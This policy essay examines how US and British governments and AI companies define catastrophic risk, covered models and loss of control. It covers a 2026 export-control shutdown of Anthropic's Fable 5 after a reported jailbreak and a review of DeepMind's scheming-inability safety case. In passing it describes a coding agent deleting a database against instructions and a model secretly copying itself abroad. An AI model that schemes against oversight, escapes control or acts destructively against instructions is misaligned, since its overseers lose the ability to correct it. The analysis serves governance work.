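The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contains the executive order that President Biden signed that October. It dealt with ordinary and severe harms together, from fraud, discrimination and lost jobs to weapons. For the severe ones it created a category called the "dual-use foundation model". This was a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well,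 at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples of such risks:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use CBRN weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in many kinds of targets
- evading human control or oversight through deception or concealment

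The list of dangers began with "such as", so officials could have added others. A model that could crash the bond market might have qualified as a serious risk to national economic security. The definition had no severity threshold. It also ignored safeguards, so a model that would refuse every dangerous request still counted if it had the underlying ability. That was sensible, because users can find ways around safeguards and anyone who steals the model can remove them. The minimum size had the same weakness as the compute thresholds in later laws, because it excluded small distilled models no matter how well they could hack.

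President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and the category went with it.

### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the British one the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said the institute's work would not change, which suggests the new name was partly a signal to other governments.

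This remit does not match catastrophic risk. A single fraud or abusive image is an ordinary harm, but the institute covers both because criminals cause them on purpose. Discrimination by a hiring tool might affect more people, but it has no attacker and is out of scope. "Security" here seems to mean protection from people with bad intentions, at whatever scale they operate.

In June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems. This focus favours dangers for which good tests already exist. Testers can ask a model to break into a practice network,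 but they would find it much harder to demonstrate in advance that a model will escape its developer's control.

The centre has since changed its name again, to include "superintelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press story from November 2026, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In August members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports on particular models. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that politics will influence the centre's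 findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money.

Britain also replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, so the new name cannot explain why the American centre is so much weaker. Less money and less stable leadership are more likely reasons.

### How a model becomes "covered"

After Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of Mythos in April 2026, President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It introduced the "covered frontier model" and a procedure for reviewing one before release:

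1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber tasks. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as covered.
2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model has passed that threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
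3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a company planned to give a model to some banks and hospitals on 1 March 2027, the government could start testing it on 30 January. The banks and hospitals could then repair the flaws the model found in their systems before criminals had access to it. In the hospital attack described earlier, a head start of a few weeks might have given the hospital enough time to fix the login server.

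An earlier draft reportedly allowed up to 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The White House withdrew that draft in May after the president reportedly worried that it would put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones.

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary, and the order states that it creates no mandatory licence or permit. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, took this as evidence that the administration had little desire to regulate AI. Two law firms were more cautious. Arnold & Porter pointed out that the order does not specify what happens to a company that declines to take part, and Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become expected practice.

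### A secret threshold

The order does not define a covered frontier model, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations called the definition the order's most consequential provision and the hardest to carry out. The agencies finished their framework in August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

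Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to see the government's secret AI evaluation framework. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but they were almost entirely blacked out, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in early November the administration declined to produce the key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

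There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to fail them, and foreign spies could learn which kinds of attack worry the NSA most. But the threshold is separate from the tests. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government has for decades published simple limits in its export rules, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

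The comparison is imperfect because anyone can look up a key length in a product specification, whereas hacking skill can only be measured by testing. The NSA could still publish a description in words of which models are covered, such as any model that can take over a typical company network without human help. Developers could build their own practice networks to get a rough idea of whether their models are covered, and the official networks could remain secret.

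Without such a description, a company whose model succeeds in 70% of its own hacking tests cannot tell whether the model exceeds the threshold. Ropes & Gray notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered. They can find out only by asking the government, so secrecy makes a voluntary consultation hard to avoid. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA treats companies with similar models alike.

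### One hazard out of several

The benchmark measures only cyber capability. The table compares the 2023 and 2026 definitions for four invented models, each with 200 billion parameters and one outstanding ability.

| What the model can do | Dual-use foundation model (2023) | Covered frontier model (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Break into well-defended networks | Yes | Yes, if it passes the secret threshold |
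| Guide a novice through making a pathogen | Yes | No |
| Deceive its testers to escape oversight | Yes | No |
| Trigger a collapse in the bond market | Possibly, as a risk to the national economy | No |

A general-purpose model that excels at hacking will usually be among the best at biology too, so a cyber threshold could cover many of the models that matter for other reasons. Once a model is covered, the order's access clause doesn't limit the government to cyber tests, so officials could use the 30 days to ask it about pathogens.

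That defence fails for specialised models. A company that trained a model mainly on genetic data could produce a dangerous system that does poorly on every hacking test. Developers can also remove one ability and leave others in place, so a model with weakened cyber skills might fall below the threshold while keeping its knowledge of biology.

The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as building human values into models, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks. Federal policy still addresses control over AI systems. Three days after the order, President Trump signed a memorandum requiring that AI systems adopted by national security agencies be reliable, steerable and controllable. But that requirement applies only to systems the government uses, so it does not address a commercial model that evades its developer's control.

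### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Ten days after the voluntary procedure began, the Commerce Department imposed a legal requirement on Anthropic. On 12 June 2026, the company received a letter from Lutnick about its two most advanced models: Mythos 5, which was available only to a restricted group, and Fable 5, a public version with safeguards meant to block hacking. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, reports that Anthropic now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. Lutnick gave no reason for the requirement.

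The restriction applied to foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

The two sides gave very different accounts of the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's version, as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. By his account, a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable.

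Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the same jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter that nothing about Fable 5 was uniquely dangerous.

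Both accounts could be partly true. A jailbreak that exposes trivial flaws in one test might expose serious ones in another, and Anthropic acknowledged that testers would probably find a much broader jailbreak eventually. The danger depends on how much the model adds to what attackers can already do. The FRONTIER Act would have made that the central issue, because its weapons pathway requires help that is "not publicly available". Export law did not require Lutnick to address that issue in the letter.

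### What export law asks

Export controls concern who receives a technology and what they might use it for. Lutnick relied on an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but had never used one this broadly.

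The legal basis for Lutnick's restriction looks weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that he cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but his restriction also covered people elsewhere, such as a nurse in Canada. He also did not identify a military-intelligence use for either model.

It is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export", but someone who types a question into Fable sees the answer and not the weights or source code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that falls outside these rules.

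The government's best argument is that a foreign laboratory could distil the model by questioning it. Harvard Law Review responds that engineers can, with effort, reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude that version. Rozenshtein offers the government another argument, that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they help someone carry out a cyberattack. It would be easier to justify blocking certain answers on that basis than blocking the whole model. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use, evidently doubting that existing law covered it.

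A legal technology firm sued on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, before the courts could settle the matter. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the technology could end up with the wrong people. Bove (2026) reports that he also spoke of ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. AI researchers use that word to mean something quite different. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. The Atlantic Council reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, and that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

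Officials never publicly identified a specific threat or estimated deaths or damage. They did not have to, because export law has no severity threshold. They could have sent the same letter about a model that could shut down a power network or one that could only help a foreign army read intercepted mail faster. This flexibility is useful against espionage, where the harm may never be measurable, but it is a poor basis for shutting down a product with hundreds of millions of users, because nobody can tell whether the danger justified the shutdown.

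Anthropic's history with the administration made the lack of reasons look worse. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic was fighting that decision in court. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. This does not prove retaliation, because the reported jailbreak was of Anthropic's model, but a published standard would have made it easier to test whether retaliation was the motive.

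### Licensing without a licence

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The company had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article in Lawfare, describes the result as a "de facto" licensing system. Conner had set out the reasoning in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. The government now sets the standards for powerful models, influences who gets early access and decides when the public can have them. None of these steps creates a licence by itself, but a company that has watched a competitor lose its best product overnight will hesitate to refuse a request. *What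 Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank much friendlier to the administration's technology policy, had reached a similar conclusion in June.

The other side can point to the text of the order, which still rules out mandatory licensing. OpenAI could legally have gone ahead with its launch, and both companies were able to release their models publicly within weeks. A White House official told Politico that the export controls were a last resort after hours of pleading with Anthropic. Two cases in one summer are a small sample. A stronger test would be whether a developer could decline to take part and release a highly capable model without suffering consequences.

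Conner seems right about the effect, because OpenAI changed its plans and Anthropic accepted conditions on models it had not yet built. "Licensing" may even be too generous a word, since an applicant for a nuclear plant licence can read the requirements and appeal against a refusal, and AI companies are not assured of either.

Secrecy also leaves room for favouritism. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines the government naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not its Democratic counterpart. It accepts that another administration might have had good reason to restrict Mythos. It offers no evidence that such favouritism has happened, but objects that outsiders would be unable to find out.

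It is also unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The British institute helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Ending such arrangements would remove one of the better-funded groups of testers, even though the framework is intended to improve American security.

The Atlantic Council proposes public criteria, including a severity threshold to separate "a patchable bug from a national-security emergency". CAISI would examine the model, and the Commerce Department could restrict it only after a written finding. The finding would go to Congress within 48 hours, and an emergency order would lapse after 30 days without new evidence. Companies may stop volunteering information to CAISI if it can lead to a shutdown, so under the proposal, the review thresholds would not depend on what companies disclose.

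### Do loose terms lower military standards?

So far the worry has been that security language gives officials too much power over companies. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) raise a different one in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, arguing that vague talk of AI safety lets armed forces adopt systems that would fail ordinary engineering standards. They call this "safety revisionism". Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry.

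Khlaaf and Myers West begin their history with Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr thought that experts should calculate a danger and that society, through its political institutions, should decide how much of it to tolerate. For nuclear power, he suggested a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that no comparable public decision exists for AI. Developers have filled the gap with their own terms, and appeals to an arms race with China have made lower standards seem acceptable.

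In traditional engineering, a system is safe if it does not harm people or its surroundings in a particular use. AI companies often use "safety" to mean that a model follows its designers' intentions or lacks dangerous capabilities. Khlaaf and Myers West object that a model can meet both criteria and still be unfit for use in a weapon. A targeting system might follow every instruction and contain no information about pathogens, yet mistake an ambulance for a missile launcher.

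Engineers grade safety equipment on four standard levels, according to how often it fails when needed. Equipment at the lowest level may fail in 1–10% of cases, and equipment at the highest level in no more than 0.01%. Some AI developers have instead proposed to show that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without giving a failure rate or defining catastrophe.

Starr also distinguished between the risk of one event that kills many people and each individual's risk of death. Severity thresholds account only for the first. If a military model wrongly identified targets in 60 separate strikes over a year, and each strike killed one civilian in a region of 600,000 people, no strike would come near a threshold of fifty victims. Yet the yearly death rate would be 100 per million, which is Starr's upper limit for nuclear power.

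Khlaaf and Myers West find that the Pentagon itself took the weaker approach. Task Force Lima, its group for evaluating generative AI, tested general capabilities instead of following established defence practice. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a specific aircraft design against requirements for its intended use. The task force was later replaced by a unit for rapid experiments. The Navy's chief information officer had meanwhile warned that commercial models had inherent security weaknesses and did not recommend them for operations.

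The weakest part of their case is the suggestion that dangerous AI capabilities are largely speculative. The hacking abilities that prompted the June 2026 order are real, and people discovered them through capability tests. Traditional safety analysis also needs a defined use. That works for a targeting system on a particular ship, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list every plan its users might have, including criminal plans.

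Egan, Michaels and Withers argue in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* for treating advanced AI as a security problem. Private companies understand the technology best, but they lack expertise in national security and have little commercial reason to protect the country as a whole. The government therefore needs its own technical staff, emergency plans and regular exercises with AI companies. They also argue that preparation protects innovation. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set nuclear energy back by decades, and an AI disaster could do the same to the American AI industry.

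On this view, a security framing is a reason for more oversight, whereas Khlaaf and Myers West expect it to lead to less. Events in June 2026 support both sides. The administration cited national security to take a commercial model away from the public, and in the same month it directed its agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to national security staff.

The security framing works best against outsiders, such as spies, terrorists and hostile states. It gives less protection from mistakes by a country's own forces, and American definitions of catastrophic risk also leave out those mistakes when the activity is lawful. Khlaaf and Myers West's older methods are a better guide to such mistakes. The Pentagon already has a system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, that defines acceptable levels of risk. Under that standard, the Pentagon could require a measured failure rate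 before any model helps to choose a target.

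## What happens when a key term is left undefined?

SB 53 and similar laws leave developers to decide which capabilities make a model dangerous. Developers explain those decisions in frontier safety frameworks, company policies that became common after a 2024 international summit in Seoul. Every framework depends on how much harm the company is trying to prevent, but several never specify that amount.

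### Five companies and one attack

OpenAI uses two definitions of catastrophic risk. The first version of its main policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, defined it as a risk of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or of severe harm or death to "many individuals". The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), uses the term "severe harm" instead and replaces "many" with thousands of people dead or gravely injured. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with Californian and EU law, includes any risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It warns that the company's other framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The two definitions differ at least 40-fold in deaths and 200-fold in damage.

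Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It sets no numerical threshold. Anthropic addresses the legal definitions in separate documents, as OpenAI does.

The wording below for the other three companies comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), a study by the nonprofit SaferAI. Suppose terrorists use a model to shut down a power grid, killing 300 people and costing $5 billion.

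| Framework | What the company wants to prevent | Does the attack qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, main policy | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No |
| OpenAI, legal compliance | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion | Yes |
| Anthropic | Existential threats, destabilised global systems and the like | Probably not |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", with no definition | Unclear |
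| Meta | A list of outcomes, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company | Depends on how the attackers got in |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure | Yes |

Meta's list also includes widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud, so it could cover the thousands of voice frauds that the American laws leave out. xAI's numbers apply only to misuse, and the company set none for loss of control.

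OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its main policy, the Preparedness Framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was still using the policy on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking.

Vague wording has already made one of Anthropic's thresholds unworkable. Until May 2026, its policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could "significantly help" moderately resourced groups make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged in April that "many models already" gave significant help if the phrase was read literally. Anthropic still concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, had not crossed the threshold, because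 the literal reading did not match the danger it had in mind.

Anthropic may well have been right about the danger, but its conclusion contradicted its policy. The company revised the threshold in May, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). The threshold now covers a model that could replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world who can design such weapons, where the result could be at least as bad as COVID-19. Experts can still disagree about whether a model meets that description, but they now share a definition of the threshold.

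### How much risk is acceptable?

A company needs both a severity threshold and a decision about how likely a disaster must be for the company to stop a release. Engineers call this combination a risk tolerance. For example, an airline might accept one fatal crash in ten million flights.

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. On risk tolerance, which was among the weakest areas, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, while almost every other company scored below 10%.

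These scores are low even though the companies published numbers, because the numbers cover only severity. OpenAI's policy specifies thousands of deaths but not whether a one-in-a-hundred or one-in-a-million chance of them would be acceptable. No company in the study expressed its tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, or described how it had chosen its limits. Google DeepMind has written that society should decide which harms are severe, yet the study gave it only 10% for seeking outside guidance, based on references to research and industry forums.

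The study measures what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a short policy could score badly. Its standards are also deliberately ambitious, since nuclear engineers have had decades to develop theirs. But a company that combined the best existing practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 54%, three times the median, so overly high standards don't fully explain the low scores.

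### The reviewers who had to define "severe harm"

Google DeepMind's missing definition caused a practical problem when outsiders tried to check its work. In 2025 the company published a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. Barrett and five colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing it for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

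The safety case gave examples of severe harms, such as cyberattacks and persuasion, but did not indicate their scale. A related DeepMind paper described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity". Under that description, human extinction counts, but a self-driving car crash does not, because fatal crashes happen regularly. The paper left everything in between for society to judge. The reviewers objected that society has not agreed on a line, so DeepMind needed to specify what scale of harm its argument covered.

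The reviewers built their own definition from New York's RAISE Act and the British NPSA's "severe" level. Both sources supported a figure of about $1 billion, and the thresholds for deaths and casualties came from the NPSA. The definition covers a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The main text of the review gives a range of 100 to 1,000 deaths, which, read literally, would exclude an incident that killed 5,000 people. The appendix drops the upper limit.

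This choice affected their verdict on the argument. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause it. The reviewers looked for counterexamples and found the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which nobody had tried to hide and whose estimated cost in Britain alone exceeded their $1 billion threshold. The update therefore caused severe harm by the reviewers' definition, which made DeepMind's assumption wrong. DeepMind could answer, using its own description of severe harm, that a wave of crashed computers did not significantly harm humanity.

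The reviewers' second counterexample doesn't meet their own definition. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million, less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Their conclusion still holds, because one good counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim. But the mistake suggests how easily people revert to an intuitive sense of "severe" even after they have set a numerical threshold.

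A definition alone would not have fixed the safety case. The reviewers could not tell whether it covered only the model or also the tools connected to it. They judged that DeepMind's tests only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked dangerous abilities in real use. It was also unclear whether the company had relied on the safety case in deciding to release the model. More evidence could settle most of those points, but not the dispute over whether the CrowdStrike update was severe, because the two sides could agree on every fact about the update and still disagree.

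Google DeepMind made this criticism possible by publishing its argument, and the reviewers thought other developers should publish theirs. The review's findings are not fully independent of the study of company frameworks, because Henry Papadatos of SaferAI helped conceive the review and co-wrote the study.

### "Severe risk" in a federal law

In legislation, an undefined term can determine who has legal protection. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on frontier AI. The law would require CAISI, the federal testing centre, to evaluate the most capable models before release, though the centre could not block their release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, examines the proposal provision by provision.

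Khan found that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", although several duties depend on the term. Companies would have to evaluate their models for severe risks. They could not punish employees who reported such risks, and they would remain liable for severe harms.

Suppose an engineer warns that a new model could help someone kill 200 people, and her employer fires her. The law protects her if "severe" is defined as in OpenAI's compliance document, which sets the threshold well below 200 deaths, but 200 deaths are too few under the definition in the company's main policy. She might still have protection under another heading, such as "safety failures", but Khan points out that none of these terms is precise enough for a retaliation case. An engineer who cannot tell in advance whether the law covers her may decide to keep quiet.

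Khan also objects to tying liability to the size of the harm. Courts usually consider conduct, such as whether a company was negligent, and a negligent company can owe damages for a single injury. Khan reads the blueprint as leaving people who suffer significant but less than severe harm without a remedy. This reading may go too far, since OpenAI did not propose to abolish ordinary negligence claims. But the blueprint doesn't explain how its liability principle would fit with them.

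The blueprint would also make companies report "critical safety incidents" and "dangerous model behavior". Khan expects a long fight over both terms and cites the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022. By June 2026, there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report under that law. Officials could be overwhelmed with reports of trivial events if the definition is too broad, or miss real attacks if it is too narrow.

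For AI, Congress would have existing laws to work from, because the blueprint names those of California, New York and Illinois as its foundation. Legislators could copy the numbers in those laws. The numbers would help less with two other dangers on OpenAI's list, loss of control and recursive self-improvement (in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI), because there is no accepted way to measure either.

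OpenAI wants federal law to displace state laws on "the same frontier safety risks", another phrase it leaves undefined. If Congress displaced SB 53 before defining the federal terms, companies would no longer have to follow California's definition and would not yet have a federal one to follow. Khan considers this the most serious danger in the plan.

### Degrees of lost control

The term "loss of control" has the opposite problem because its many definitions conflict. The EU's Code of Practice requires only that people can no longer reliably direct a model, while the *International AI Safety Report* requires that they have no clear path to regaining control. The first definition arguably covers a coding agent that deletes a company's database against instructions, but the second does not, because the user could switch the agent off.

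In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) warn that this confusion could lead officials to raise the alarm over minor malfunctions, or to miss early signs of serious ones. They propose three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
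- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

They derived these degrees from 130 publications by academics, think tanks and government agencies. They looked for passages that explained in detail how an AI system could cause a particular outcome, then kept those that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. This left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, and the others include pandemics, a war and failures of critical infrastructure.

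Stix and colleagues placed the 12 scenarios on a chart, with severity on one axis and persistence on the other. They used economic cost to measure both, on a logarithmic scale that reaches 100 at $550 trillion:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, which scores 62. It comes from a 2011 US government assessment that counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses. The researchers adjusted that figure for inflation.

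The chart supports the three degrees less than it seems to. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios would cost $30 billion, which scores 71, so none of them counts as a deviation. Each scenario has the same cost estimate on both axes, so the chart cannot show whether a disaster is brief or persistent. A two-day blackout and a slow sabotage campaign would occupy the same point if each cost $50 billion.

The boundary is also debatable. The 2011 assessment used a threshold of $100 million for attacks on physical infrastructure. If an AI agent went out of control and wrecked $500 million worth of power equipment, the incident would pass that threshold but count only as a deviation on the new scale.

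A larger problem is that the cost of an incident becomes clear only afterwards. If a model secretly copied itself to servers abroad, it might cause no economic damage on the first day, when officials most needed to know how worried to be. They could judge the danger better by how hard the model was to stop than by how much money had been lost so far.

The labels are still useful, and their creators don't claim the boundaries are exact. A word like "deviation" lets a company report a deleted database as a real failure of control without implying that humanity is in danger.

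### Measuring the harm a model adds

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a more ambitious remedy. For misuse, Anterola and colleagues would express companies' differing thresholds in a common unit, the expected harm that a model adds to what would happen without AI. For each type of attack, they calculate:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

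Suppose criminals attempt 10,000 attacks a year on small firms, 1% succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 2%, the expected harm rises by $400 million to $600 million. That increase assumes the model is publicly available. If only vetted customers can use it, and this cuts the added harm to a tenth, the model adds $40 million.

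For real cyberattacks, the paper starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI. It calculates that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year. To bring that added harm down to the $1 billion figure in American laws, safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public model would give them.

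The researchers acknowledge that many of the inputs are their own assumptions. The $500 billion estimate for existing cybercrime could be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion. The calculation also ignores the use of AI for defence, although about 73% of the added harm comes from phishing and other unsophisticated attacks, which defenders already use AI to stop. If defenders stopped all of those attacks, $18.25 billion of added harm would remain. Using the lowest estimate for existing cybercrime as well would reduce that to about $3.7 billion. The conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion a year therefore looks more reliable than any particular estimate.

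However, the comparison with American law sets a yearly total of $67.9 billion, made up mostly of small crimes, against a threshold of $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Any method that multiplies probability by severity can also rank many small frauds above one rare disaster. This one is well suited to comparing models and safeguards, but it needs a separate severity threshold to identify catastrophes.

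The paper proposes using a test, rather than the dollar figure, to decide when safeguards are necessary. In the test, a model tries to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with a fixed amount of computation. Any complete success would trigger stronger safeguards. No model released before 2026 completed the attack, but two models released in April 2026 did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 at first and 6 of 10 in a later evaluation.

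These results had very different consequences under the two companies' policies. OpenAI had a threshold for cyber capabilities, classified GPT-5.5 as having crossed it and introduced extra safeguards. Anthropic had never set one. Its earlier policy named cyberattacks as a possible danger but put off choosing a threshold, and in February the company dropped the category, so the more capable model triggered no requirements under its policy. Anthropic could still take precautions, but outsiders had no published commitment to judge them against.

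The proposed test has its own flaw, because a single lucky run can trigger it even though the paper meant to prevent this. The test requires the lower end of a statistical confidence interval to be above zero, but with the method the paper specifies, any success meets that requirement. One success in 10 attempts, for instance, gives a lower limit of about 0.25%. Requiring the lower limit to exceed 5%, for example, would solve the problem.

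The paper gives no number for biological weapons because sophisticated attacks are so rare that researchers have no record from which to estimate attempts, success rates or deaths. Existing tests also cover only parts of the process, mostly the knowledge involved, while the main obstacles are still physical steps such as producing and spreading the agent. Companies describe this danger in similar language, but that helps little if nobody can measure the danger.

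### The case for vagueness

Companies have some good reasons to avoid precise commitments. Anthropic argues that it cannot specify in advance which tests will reveal a danger or which safeguards will be sufficient, because AI is developing too quickly. Its policy therefore recommends that developers make a strong argument that a model is safe, but does not prescribe the argument's form.

An early version of Anthropic's policy required tests every three months. One round finished three days late because staff were improving the tests. Anthropic had to record this as a failure to follow its policy, even though the delay had produced better results. It later extended the interval to six months and concluded, partly from this experience, that its rules needed more flexibility.

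A precise line also lets developers avoid a rule by staying just below it. A developer can stop training at 9 × 10²⁵ operations to avoid a law that applies above 10²⁶. The 32-step hacking test has a similar weakness, because a model that fails with a fixed amount of computation may succeed with more. If developers do not know exactly where a regulator will draw the line, they have a reason to stay well away from it.

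Leaving a term undefined works best when someone other than the developer interprets it. Courts have given "negligence" a workable meaning by applying it to thousands of disputes, and a company cannot simply declare that it was careful. In a voluntary framework, the company interprets its own words. Anthropic notes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and it would prefer independent bodies to judge them.

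A company can also avoid being held to a precise threshold by deleting it. According to Stelling and colleagues, a draft of xAI's framework included specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. xAI's Grok 4, released that July, had exceeded the draft's cyber capability thresholds. The study doesn't establish why xAI removed the thresholds, but the vaguer version made it harder for anyone to object.

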